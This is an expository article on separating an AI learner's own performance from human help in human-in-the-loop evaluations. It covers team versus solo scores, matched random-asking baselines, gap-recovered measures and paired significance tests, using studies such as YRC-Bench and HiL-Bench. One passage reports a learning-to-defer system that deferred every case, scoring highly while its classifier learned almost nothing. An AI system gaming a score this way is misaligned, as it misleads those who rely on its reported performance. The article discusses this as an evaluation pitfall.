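# Separating a Learner's Own Performance from Human Help in Human-in-the-Loop Evaluations

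## What a score contains when a human can help

A human-in-the-loop evaluation is a test of an AI system in which a person, or a program standing in for a person, can answer the system's questions, correct its work or take over from it. Such tests are common because many systems are used this way. For example, a medical classifier passes images it is unsure about to a doctor, and a coding agent (a language model that runs tools and edits files over many steps) stops to ask an engineer what a requirement means. The result is usually a single number, the share of cases or tasks that came out right. This number measures the joint performance of the system and the human, but readers often take it for the system's own performance, which can be very different.

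Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a neural network that reads mammograms and refers the hard ones to a radiologist. The network gave each exam a score between 0 and 1 for suspicion of cancer. It classed exams below a lower threshold as normal, flagged those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and referred the rest. For the referred exams, the simulation used the radiologist's decision already on file from the screening programme. On 82,851 exams from two sites that were new to the network, the network alone found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the normal exams. A radiologist alone found 87.2% and cleared 93.4%, while the network with referral found 89.8% and cleared 94.3%.

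Alone, the network was worse than a radiologist on both measures, although the last pair of figures, seen by itself, might suggest that it reads mammograms better. The study is several years old, but the distinction between AI working alone and AI working with a radiologist still matters. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, finds randomised evidence that AI cuts radiologists' workload while cancer detection holds steady or rises. It finds no evidence yet that would support replacing radiologists with autonomous AI.

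### Terms

The *learner* is the AI system the evaluator wants to measure. The *helper* is the person, or the program standing in for one, who can assist the learner during testing or training. An *oracle* is a helper whose answers are treated as always right and never checked, though they can be wrong.

Help comes in two forms. In a *takeover*, the helper answers or acts in the learner's place, as the radiologist does with a referred mammogram. With *advice*, the learner must still use what it is told. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask, uses advice. The agent can send questions to a simulated human collaborator through a tool named ask_human, which returns text, but the agent must finish the task itself.

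The *solo score* is the learner's score on all test cases with no help available. The *team score* is the score of learner and helper together on the same cases. The *ask-rate* is the share of cases, or of steps, on which the learner asks for help, so its value depends on the unit counted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) defines it as the share of sessions with at least one question. By that definition, GPT-5.2 had an ask-rate of 52% over 100 sessions, though it asked 89 questions in total, often more than one per session.

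### The team-score identity

For takeovers, simple bookkeeping fixes the team score. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, the paper that proposed "learning to defer", wrote the output on a single case as

$$\hat{Y} = (1-s)\,\hat{Y}_M + s\,\hat{Y}_D,$$

where $\hat{Y}_M$ is the model's prediction, $\hat{Y}_D$ is the human decision-maker's, and $s$ is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it answers. Exactly one of the two predictions counts on each case. Now score each output as right or wrong and average over all cases. With $q$ for the ask-rate (here the share of cases), $a_K$ for the learner's accuracy on the cases it keeps and $h$ for the helper's accuracy on the handed-over cases,

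$$\text{team score} = (1-q)\,a_K + q\,h.$$

The solo score has the same first term. In the second, the learner's own accuracy on the handed-over cases, $a_H$, takes the helper's place:

$$\text{solo score} = (1-q)\,a_K + q\,a_H.$$

Subtracting leaves $q\,(h - a_H)$, the ask-rate times the effect of the takeover on the handed-over cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) proves the same relation for any test set where the model's predictions are available for every case. The subtraction assumes that the learner gives the same answers on the kept cases whether or not a helper is available. This assumption is safe for a fixed classifier but less safe for an agent that may attempt harder steps when it has someone to fall back on.

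An invented example makes the sizes concrete. A learner faces 1,000 cases, keeps 600 and hands over 400.

| | Cases | Learner right | Helper right | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 600 | 540 | – | 540 |
| Handed over | 400 | 160 (had it answered) | 380 | 380 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | – | 920 |

The solo score is 70% and the team score is 92%. The helper is right on 95% of the 400 handed-over cases, and the learner would have been right on 40% of them, so the difference is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.40), or 22 points. Some reports of such systems also give the learner's accuracy on the cases it kept, which here is 90%. That figure is correct for those 600 cases, but it overestimates the learner's solo score on all 1,000 by 20 points because the learner kept the cases it found easy.

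The formula for the team score does not include $a_H$. The learner's solo score would be 54% if it failed on all 400 handed-over cases and 94% if it got them all right, but the team score is 92% either way. An evaluator who has only the team's results, the ask-rate and both accuracies in the identity therefore cannot narrow the solo score beyond that range. Measuring $a_H$ requires running the learner on the cases it handed over.

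Published results show differences of about this size. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports 89.1% for its best system with deferral and 76.3% for the standalone classifier.

The identity also lets us calculate a number that a results table leaves out. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) paired a classifier with a helper that could predict only some of the 100 classes in a harder photograph set. With a helper that knew 50 classes, the system was right on 83.8% of cases; the classifier kept 74.5% of them and was right on 86.4% of those it kept. The helper must then have been right on about 76% of the cases it received, well above the half expected from a random draw, because the classifier sent it mostly cases it could handle. So even $h$ depends on which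 cases the classifier sends, and the helper's accuracy on some other test cannot be used in its place.

Papers in this field often plot accuracy against the share of cases deferred to a human. As *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes for its own curves, accuracy at 0% deferral is the base model's, and accuracy at 100% is the expert's. A system that defers every case therefore gets the expert's score, regardless of what the learner can do.

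### Two comparisons that mislead

Suppose a buyer compares the team from the example, which scores 92%, with a rival system that scores 85% alone. The team looks 7 points better, but the learner scores only 70% alone, 15 points below the rival. The rival might also do better with the same helper. If it handed over 400 cases and the helper got 95% of those right, it would match the team's 92% by getting 90% of the remaining cases right. That is 5 points above its average over all cases, so it would need only a modest ability to predict which cases it will get wrong.

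Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme real case in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. They trained image classifiers alongside five human annotators, using six training methods, and reported the accuracy of the whole system and of the classifier separately. All six systems scored between 95.0% and 96.0%. In five of them, the classifier itself was right about 89% of the time. In the sixth, it was right 11.6% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten classes, because the system had learned to defer every case. That system scored 95.0%, so a ranking by overall accuracy would place it above an ordinary classifier working alone, which scored 88.9%, even though its own classifier had learned almost nothing.

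Training can contribute to the problem. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) found that under two common training objectives, the classifier's own accuracy fell steadily as the number of available experts grew. A developer who tracks only the system's overall accuracy could miss this decline.

Giving both systems the same helper does not by itself make the comparison fair. For example, two learners might share an oracle that is right 95% of the time. Learner A scores 60% alone and asks for help on a random 80% of cases, while Learner B scores 80% alone and asks on a random 10%.

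$$\text{A with oracle: } 0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 88\%$$

$$\text{B with oracle: } 0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 81.5\%$$

A wins by 6.5 points, even though it is the weaker learner by 20 points and chooses its questions at random. It wins because it asked for help on 800 of every 1,000 cases, while B asked on 100. If B's rate stayed the same, A would win at any ask-rate above about 61%. At equal ask-rates, B would win unless both handed over every case. This is why matched random asking is used as a baseline. It asks for help as often as the learner did, but at randomly chosen moments.

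### Three questions in one number

A team score mixes three separate skills: doing the task, choosing when to ask for help, and using the answers.

The solo score measures skill at the task. Skill at choosing when to ask for help is harder to measure, because a good choice depends on the helper as well as the learner. Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer classifier that correctly rates itself as unreliable on non-pigmented melanoma. If the doctor is even less reliable on those cases, the classifier should still answer. The learner can decide based on its own weaknesses alone only if the helper is equally good on every case, as an oracle is assumed to be. A learner that chooses well with an oracle in the laboratory may therefore choose badly with a particular doctor.

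In a takeover, the helper's answer becomes the output, so the learner's use of answers doesn't affect the score. With advice, it can affect the score a good deal. The learner's accuracy after hearing the advice then replaces $h$ in the identity, and that accuracy depends on both how good the advice was and what the learner did with it. If the helper in the running example gave sound advice on 380 of the 400 cases and the learner turned only 300 of them into right answers, the team would score 84%, even though the helper was no worse than before.

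*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests agents that work over many sessions and can learn a user's rules by asking. It separately measures how often an agent asks, how much of the needed information it gets by asking, and how often it later applies what it learned. When the test forced one question in every learning session, the agents asked more but were no better at picking what to ask. Accuracy in applying the rules was also lower with forced asking, though this is a correlation across a handful of models and the reason for it is unknown.

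We also can't infer much about the other skills from the ask-rate. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%. The two models (both since superseded) differ in ability at the task, and perhaps a model that struggles more also asks more, so these results aren't evidence that questions do harm.

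### When the team score is the right measure

The team score is still useful if the same helper will be present in use, and as available as in the test, because it then measures the performance the user will get. The solo score describes a model working alone, which won't happen in that setting. Madras and colleagues argued on these grounds that developers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline when their model is one part of it. Medical regulators take a similar position. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), from the British medicines regulator MHRA, restates a principle agreed with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2021, that the focus should be on the performance of the human-AI team. The American text, quoted in HealthExec's *10 principles that 3 regulators deem essential for healthcare AI development*, adds "rather than just the performance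 of the model in isolation", which allows developers to report both scores.

"The same helper" must mean the same competence and availability, as well as the same person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose competence changes as they tire. A team score measured with a fresh reader in the morning may not hold for that reader in the afternoon. If the helper in the running example had time for only half of the 400 handed-over cases, picked at random, and the learner had to answer the rest, the team would average 81%.

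A high team score also doesn't establish whether the pairing is worthwhile. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) compare the human alone, the agent alone and the two together, and count the pairing as worthwhile only if it outperforms both the human and the agent alone. In all six clinical settings they reanalysed, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, the pair did better than either alone. A hospital that compared only assisted and unassisted doctors would have missed that the model alone was more accurate, though it may have had other reasons for keeping a doctor in charge.

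The team score is the wrong measure when the helper will be absent, or when the claim is about the learner itself, such as that it is better than another learner or can work unattended. The hardest cases are those where nobody logged the help. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes a metric that "tacitly" measures a human and an AI together, because the user picks tasks that suit the AI, corrects its outputs, solves subtasks and steers the work over several turns. The learner in such data may never have asked for help, so its recorded ask-rate would be zero, and applying the identity to that record would wrongly give the team score as the learner's own.

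## Running the same tasks with no help, full help and random help

An evaluator who controls the test can separate the learner's work from the helper's by running the same tasks at least four times and changing only when help arrives. In the never-ask run, the learner works alone, which gives its solo score. In the always-ask run, it gets help at every opportunity. In the third run, it follows its own asking rule, which gives the usual team score. In the matched random run, it asks at random, but at the same rate as under its own rule. Sometimes the evaluator can add a run with a near-ideal asking rule, built with information the learner doesn't have during the test, to find out how much better the asking could have been.

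### Keeping everything else the same

The tasks, the learner and the helper must not change between runs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows how to arrange this for language-model agents. In its case study, an agent has to choose the cheapest supplier, out of four, that can deliver in time, but the person who set the task hasn't given the maximum delivery time. The agent can search six documents for this limit or ask a scripted human, who gives the true answer when the human is available. The study tests four policies for searching, working and asking, including one that always asks. It keeps the documents, the outcome of each search attempt and the periods when the human can answer the same for every policy, so easier documents or a more available human can't explain why one policy beats another.

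For the never-ask run, the evaluator should remove the help channel and tell the agent it is gone. An agent that can still send questions may waste steps on them and score below its true solo level.

The learner's own rule has to run before the random one, because the random run uses the learner's ask-rate. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (2026), which deals with systems that forecast when a conversation will break down, has a random baseline of this sort. It takes the probability of deferring a decision from the training data or, in a variant, from the test data. The test rate is safer for matched random asking. If a learner asks on 30% of training cases and 40% of test cases, a baseline set to 30% gets less help than the learner did.

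With language-model agents, capping the number of questions is often easier than setting a rate. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), the agent is told how many optional questions it may ask, and any beyond that are refused. Steps that the task's rules require, such as verifying the user's identity, don't count towards the cap. A cap alone doesn't equalize the amount of help across agents, since one may use its whole allowance and another only half, so the evaluator still has to count the questions in each run.

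When the help is advice, the random-help run also needs someone to write the questions. The simplest solution is probably to interrupt the learner at each randomly chosen moment and have it write the question itself. The learner then writes the questions in both runs, and the runs differ in when it asks.

### Splitting the 22 points

In the running example, the helper is right on 95% of the 400 handed-over cases. Suppose it is also right on 95% of all 1,000 cases.

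| Run | Cases with help | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never-ask | 0 | 70% |
| Matched random asking | 400 | 80% |
| The learner's own rule | 400 | 92% |
| Always-ask | 1,000 | 95% |

In the random run, the learner answers 600 randomly chosen cases and gets 420 (70%) right. The helper gets 380 of the other 400 right. The total is 800 of 1,000, or 80%, which is 10 points above never-ask. The learner's own rule also uses 400 takeovers but gains 22 points. So 10 of the 22 points come from having a helper take 400 random cases, and the other 12 come from choosing which cases the helper takes.

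The 12 points could arise in two ways. Write $a$ for the solo score and $\bar h$ for the helper's accuracy on all cases, and keep $q$, $h$ and $a_H$ from the team-score identity (the ask-rate, and the accuracy of the helper and of the learner on the handed-over cases). Then

$$\text{team score} - \text{random score} = q\,\big[(a - a_H) + (h - \bar h)\big].$$

The term $a - a_H$ is large when the learner hands over cases it is more likely than usual to get wrong on its own. The term $h - \bar h$ is large when it hands over cases that suit the helper. Here the helper is equally good on all cases, so the second term is zero and the result is 0.4 × [(0.70 − 0.40) + 0] = 12 points. A learner with a specialist helper could also gain from the second term, as the photograph classifier in the previous section did when its helper knew only half of the classes.

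Gap recovered puts the gain on a scale from the never-ask score to the always-ask score. The learner's own rule recovers (92 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 0.88 of the gap, and random asking recovers 0.40. It is no accident that 0.40 is also the ask-rate. When each case is separate and the helper takes over completely, random asking at rate $q$ has an expected score of $(1-q)\,a + q\,\bar h$, so

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{(1-q)\,a + q\,\bar h - a}{\bar h - a} = \frac{q\,(\bar h - a)}{\bar h - a} = q.$$

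On a plot of accuracy against ask-rate, random asking gives a straight line from the learner's accuracy to the helper's, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* draws its random baseline this way. The evaluator can therefore calculate the random score for one-shot takeovers without running anything. A gap recovered of 0.88 means little without the ask-rate, because a learner that asked on a random 88% of cases would also reach 0.88.

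When a test has easy and hard parts, matching only the overall ask-rate would credit a learner with good choices even if it picked at random within each part. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small language model trained to decide when to call a larger one made more calls on harder benchmarks. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from two sets of 500, with solo scores of 90% and 50%, and the learner hands over 10% of the easy set and 70% of the hard one, which is still 400 cases. Random asking at those two rates scores 86%, against 80% at a flat 40%. Half of the 12 points would then come from knowing which set is hard, which the evaluator could have told the learner, and half from choosing cases within each set.

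### When one step affects the next

The straight line holds only if help on one case doesn't affect the others. In a task with many steps, it usually does. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. The learner gets each step right 80% of the time, and the helper always gets it right. The learner alone completes 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of the tasks, and always-ask completes all of them. If the helper takes over a random 40% of steps, each step succeeds 88% of the time, and the pair completes 0.88¹⁰, or 27.9%, of the tasks. Random asking therefore recovers 0.19 of the gap between the learner alone and always-ask, less than half its ask-rate of 0.4.

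The same amount of help raises the completion rate more if the evaluator concentrates it in whole tasks. If the helper takes over every step in a random 40% of the tasks and none in the rest, the pair completes 46.4% of the tasks. The gap recovered returns to 0.40 because each task is again a separate case, with either full help or none.

Random asking can also recover a far larger share of the gap than its ask-rate. Suppose a lost agent needs one hint, which it can get at any of ten steps. With a 40% chance of asking at each step, it misses the hint in only 0.6% of tasks and recovers 0.99 of the gap. So for agents, the evaluator has to run the random baseline and report whether it matched help by step or by task.

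### What always-ask measures

The always-ask run measures the helper alone when the helper takes over the task, but when the helper only gives advice, it measures how well the learner uses unlimited help. A low always-ask score can therefore mean a poor helper in the first case and a learner that can't follow good instructions in the second.

Neither quantity has to be the best possible score. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) varied the number of clarifying questions that agents could ask on airline and retail tasks. Allowing questions raised the success rate, but the rate peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. The paper attributes this to the extra exchanges cluttering the agent's context, which is plausible, but comparing success rates across limits can't establish the cause.

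Takeovers can show the same pattern. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) arranges several models in a chain, where each model passes the items it is least confident about to the next. The strongest model comes first, so the helpers are weaker than the learner overall. For three types of error, accuracy still peaked when the first model passed on 20–30% of items, presumably because the weaker models were better on some of the items it was unsure about. For another type, every hand-over rate tested made the result worse. Gap recovered doesn't work when the helper alone scores below the learner alone, because the denominator is negative and a rule that improves on both gets a negative value. The evaluator should then report the plain differences in points.

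Advice also interrupts the learner and repeats things to it, which might help even if the content is worthless. *LoopArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that guide another model through a long task, controls for this with a baseline in which a fixed program restates the goal at every handoff, whatever has happened so far. A guide that can't beat this program adds nothing beyond a reminder. The benchmark also has a baseline with no guidance. It collects both baselines once and reuses them for every guide it compares, which limits the number of extra runs.

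### Building a near-ideal rule

For one-shot takeovers, an evaluator who has recorded the learner's and the helper's answers on every case can work out afterwards the ideal rule for choosing which cases to hand over. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) does this for pairs of models. Under the ideal rule, the first cases handed over are those that the helper gets right and the learner gets wrong, followed by those where the two agree, and finally those where a takeover would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

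In the running example, the helper is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 cases. If these errors fall evenly, 15 are among the 300 cases that the learner gets wrong and 35 are among the 700 it gets right. The ideal rule hands over only the 285 cases that the helper can fix and scores 98.5%. Handing over the other cases doesn't raise the score, and the 35 that only the learner gets right lower it to 95%, the always-ask score. Even with a good helper and simple takeovers, always-ask is 3.5 points below the best score, and the ideal rule has a gap recovered of 1.14.

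Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, use the ideal rule to score a small model that hands work to a larger one. They plot accuracy against ask-rate, take the area between the small model's curve and the random line, and divide it by the area between the ideal curve and the same line. A score of 0 means no better than asking at random, and 1 means ideal. At a single ask-rate of 40%, the ratio for the running example is (92 − 80) / (98.5 − 80), or 0.65. However, they assume that the larger model is never wrong where the smaller one is right. Under that assumption the ideal rule can't exceed 95%, and the same learner scores 12 / 15, or 0.80. People do make mistakes on cases that a model gets right, so with a human helper the assumption would inflate the learner's score.

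Their experiments also show why the report has to keep the never-ask run. They trained small models to be less confident on the cases they got wrong. The settings with the best hand-over scores made the small model better at choosing when to ask, but reduced its accuracy over all cases, which is what the never-ask run measures.

No learner can match an ideal rule that knows every outcome. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives a fairer standard, the best rule for someone who knows each model's chance of being right on an input but not whether it will be right. If each takeover carries a penalty, this rule hands over when the helper's chance of being right exceeds the learner's by more than the penalty. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate those chances. For tasks with many steps, even the rule that knows every outcome can't be constructed, because nobody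 can record what would have happened after every possible pattern of help. Studies of agents instead use either a hand-written rule with access to the answer or a rule trained on the test itself.

### The 2018 navigation study

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment that included most of these baselines. It predates language-model agents and its success rates are now of historical interest, but the design is still a good model. The agent moves through a photorealistic simulation of real buildings, sees only a first-person camera view, and gets requests such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms". It can ask for help from an advisor, a program that knows the shortest path and gives advice in words on the next four moves. Each task has a time budget of at most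 25 steps, and help can cover up to 40% of it, so the agent can ask at most two or three times per task. It succeeds if it stops within two metres of a correct object.

| Asking rule | Buildings used in training | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Help first, until the budget runs out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| Random | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| Learned | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| Teacher's rule | 52.3% | 35.0% |

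In new buildings, the agent with the learned rule gained 28.1 points over the agent with no help. Asking at random accounted for 18.7 of those points, about two thirds, which leaves 9.4 for choosing when to ask. A reader who saw only the first and fourth rows would credit the learned rule with all 28.1 points.

Under the teacher's rule, which uses the map, the agent asks for help when it is more than eight metres off the shortest path, is unsure of its next move, has been stuck in one place, is about to leave the goal, or has enough requests left to cover every remaining step. The learned rule imitates the teacher's rule and almost matches it. The teacher's rule isn't an upper limit on performance, since a version with only the three conditions that don't need the map (unsure, stuck, and requests to spare) reached 35.5% in new buildings. The budget ruled out an always-ask run, so gap recovered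 can't be calculated.

In a side experiment to measure how well the agent used its advice, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the advisor with one that sent the same words but also made the moves itself. The success rate in new buildings was 34.6%, compared with 34.5% with words alone. The agent apparently lost almost nothing by having to carry out the instructions itself, although the comparison used agents picked for similar scores on a development set.

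The two-thirds figure is less reliable because each asking rule applied during training as well as testing, so the five rows describe five differently trained agents. The agent in the top row had never had an advisor, so its 6.4% isn't the solo score of the agent in the fourth row. Some of the 9.4 points may also come from better training rather than better timing during the test.

In a follow-up, *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) removed this problem by training the navigation skill first, freezing it, and then training only the asking rule. The agent could ask for a fuller description of where it was, a fuller description of the goal, or an easier subgoal on the way. Like the learned rule, the random baseline asked for the goal description at the start. It made about as many of the other two kinds of request as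 the learned rule did, but at random moments.

| Run | Known building, new start | Known building, new object | New building |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Full descriptions throughout | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| Matched random asking | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| Learned asking | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |

Choosing when to get help, rather than getting it at random, added 7 to 10 points in all three settings. This was about a sixth of the total gain in known buildings and 42% in new ones, where help of any kind improved performance less. These estimates are conservative because the random baseline also clarified the goal first, as the learned rule did.

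The row for full descriptions is the closest to an always-ask run, and in known buildings it works as an upper limit. In new buildings, the learned rule scores more than twice as high as full descriptions, and its gap recovered would be 2.6. This is because the agent with full descriptions could not ask for subgoals, which were the most useful help in unfamiliar places. To be a fair upper reference, an always-ask run has to offer every kind of help that the learner can request.

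Nguyen and colleagues also tested an agent that carried out every subgoal perfectly. With its own trained rule for asking for help, it succeeded in 92.6% of tasks in new buildings. Most of the gap between 19.8% and a good score therefore came from poor navigation over short stretches, and better timing of requests could have closed only a little of it.

### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared far more asking rules on YRC-Bench, a benchmark named after the decision to "yield or request control". Each of its 19 environments (3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks) has a training version and a harder or unfamiliar test version. A novice policy has mastered the training version, and an expert policy, also a program, is good at the test version. At every step, an asking rule decides which of them acts. This is takeover, but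 the novice can also take control back.

The developer of an asking rule has no access to the expert or to the test version, as might happen when the expert's time is expensive. To choose between candidate rules, Danesh and colleagues simulated the test on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained novice as the learner and the ordinary novice as the expert. They scored each rule by its reward minus a penalty for help, over a range of penalties.

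They tested 23 methods, including thresholds on the novice's confidence and detectors for unfamiliar inputs. A rule that called the expert at random, with a fixed probability at each step, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. No method performed best in more than 3 of the 19 environments.

Both results support only limited conclusions. With 23 methods and only 19 first places, the wins would be spread thinly even if some methods were reliably good, and a method that came second everywhere would have no wins. The random rule asked for help with the probability that did best in the staged test, so it may have used more or less help than the methods it beat. Its success shows that getting the overall amount of help right can matter more than timing, but showing that confidence thresholds time requests no better than chance would require a comparison at equal ask-rates.

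The near-ideal rule in YRC-Bench is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) on the test tasks, with the expert present. That would be cheating for a competing method, but it gives an estimate of what a good rule could achieve. On one robot task, packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest variant of the near-ideal rule scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73. The differences were larger on the other four robot tasks. In three environments, by contrast, simple methods scored close to the near-ideal rule.

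Danesh and colleagues used the same rule to find where ordinary methods fall short. Choosing perfectly among the methods' existing candidates changed little in most environments, but replacing those candidates with ones trained on the test conditions improved results greatly in 10 of the 19. The problem was therefore mostly that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule, and rarely that the developer had picked the wrong threshold.

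The novices in YRC-Bench are policies trained for particular games and tasks, so the rankings may not carry over to language-model agents. The small model in the more recent *Learning to Ask* made more calls on harder problems as well as on harder benchmarks, which gives some reason to expect language-model agents to choose better when to ask. But a learner that asks more on hard problems may still ask about ones the helper can't solve either, so its choices still need to be compared with a random run that makes the same number of calls.

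### Testing a difference on paired tasks

Scores under different asking rules are often only a few points apart, and a gap that small can be due to chance. Because every run uses the same tasks, the evaluator can compare results task by task, which is more precise than comparing two averages. For example, if a learner attempts 200 tasks with its own asking rule and again with matched random asking, the evaluator can compare the two results on each task.

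| | Solved with random asking | Failed with random asking |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with learned asking | 90 | 30 |
| Failed with learned asking | 20 | 60 |

Learned asking solves 120 tasks (60%) and random asking 110 (55%). The 150 tasks with the same result in both runs say nothing about which rule is better, so the difference depends on the 30 tasks solved only with learned asking and the 20 solved only with random asking. With $b = 30$, $c = 20$ and $n = 200$,

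$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n} = 5 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

A 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the result is compatible with no benefit from choosing. A sign test leads to the same conclusion. If each of the 50 tasks were equally likely to favour either rule, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five.

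Without the pairing, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and the evaluator would need about twice as many tasks for the same precision. Even with pairing, 200 tasks are too few here. If the true difference is 5 points and the runs disagree on a quarter of tasks, the evaluator needs nearly 800 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The paired table also shows losses that an average hides. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks, first alone and then with a trained robot policy it could call, and found 59 episodes that the agent solved alone but failed when the policy was available.

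Random asking adds noise because the score depends on which moments are drawn. The evaluator should repeat the random run several times, average the results for each task, and compare those averages with the learner's. Language-model agents also vary between runs, and *LoopArena* runs every policy three times per task in all conditions. Three runs of 200 tasks still give a sample size of 200, because repeating a task adds no information about tasks outside the set.

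Published intervals don't always include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In the 2018 navigation study, the 95% interval was ±0.3 points for random asking in new buildings and zero for no help. These intervals came from five random seeds on a fixed set of tasks, so they measure only how much the score varies when the same agent repeats the same test. The choice of about 5,000 tasks adds an uncertainty of around ±1.3 points, and probably more because the tasks came from only 18 buildings. The 9.4-point gap between learned and random asking is much larger than that uncertainty, but the half-point gap between the learned rule and its teacher is smaller.

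For scores that aren't simply pass or fail, a paired t-test on the per-task differences serves the same purpose. *Brittle by Design?* (2026), a study of aircraft coordination against simulated wildfires, is a useful template even though it has no helper. It freezes each policy, runs all of them on the same 1,000 fires per scenario, includes a random baseline, and reports the average difference per fire with a 95% interval. It also applies the Holm correction, which accounts for large differences that appear by chance among many comparisons. Four runs give six possible pairs, so the smallest of the six p-values must be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on, and testing stops at the first one that fails. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the learner asks for help at the right times can mostly avoid these stricter thresholds by naming one comparison in advance, the learner's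 own rule against matched random asking.

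## Telling missing information from missing ability

A learner that fails without help may be unable to do the task, or it may lack a fact that only the helper has. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a hotel but doesn't mention that her limit is £120 a night. An agent that books a room at £150 has failed, but even a more skilled agent could not have known the limit. A low solo score on tasks like this is weak evidence about ability.

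*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers tested 20 pairings of a language model with a harness, the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tool calls. Each of the 48 tasks had rules about what the agent could access or change. With everything spelled out, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the researchers left out the rules, the agents finished the work about as often, but all 20 pairings scored zero because every finished run broke an unstated rule.

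### The three runs

To tell whether a learner fails because it lacks information or because it lacks ability, the evaluator runs the same tasks three times. In the no-help run (the never-ask baseline), the learner gets an incomplete task description and can't ask questions. In the full-information run, it starts with everything the helper could have told it. In the help-on-request run, it gets the incomplete description and decides whether to ask.

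The full-information score measures ability. The drop from that score to the help-on-request score measures what the learner loses by having to notice that something is missing, ask for it and use the answer.

In the running example, the learner scores 70% alone and 84% with a helper whose advice it doesn't always use well. Suppose it scores 88% with full information.

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| No help | 70% |
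| Help on request | 84% |
| Full information | 88% |

The learner loses 30 points when it works alone, 18 of them because it lacks facts. It still loses the other 12 with full information, so those reflect limited ability or faulty tasks. Asking recovers 14 of the 18 points, or 0.78. This is the gap-recovered calculation with the full-information score in place of the always-ask score. Another learner might also score 70% alone but only 72% with full information. Supplying facts could help that learner only a little, but the no-help run alone can't distinguish it from the first.

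The helper must have the same information as the agent in the full-information run, and no more. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an early example of the design, tests coding agents on 500 software issues under three conditions: the full issue, a summary with details removed, or that summary plus a simulated user who has the full issue. The simulated user can also tell the agent which files need changing, which the full issue doesn't necessarily do. An agent that asks can therefore end up with more information than one given the full issue, so the drop in performance between the two runs understates what the agent loses by having to ask.

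The missing facts must also be necessary for solving the task. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, reports the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in three attempts. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without asking, 78% when it could ask, and 100% with the original descriptions, so asking recovered 58% of the loss. On a set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% without asking and gained nothing from being able to ask. Given that score without help, the model could evidently guess or do without most of the missing details, and it may have been right not to ask.

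### How HiL-Bench plants its gaps

The data company Scale AI designed *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* so that an agent can hardly ever guess what is missing. Its 300 tasks started out as complete tasks in two existing benchmarks. Half are software problems from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are BIRD questions, which an agent answers by writing a database query in SQL. Scale AI avoided the better-known SWE-Bench Verified because leading models have memorized many of its problems and could fill in the missing details without asking.

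Annotators then added 1,131 gaps, three to five per task. In 42% of them, a necessary value is missing, such as the time that counts as quick in a question about the number of "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that lists schools in southern California. The annotators weren't allowed to hide values that an experienced engineer would guess, such as three retries or port 8080, or to let the answer to one gap reveal another.

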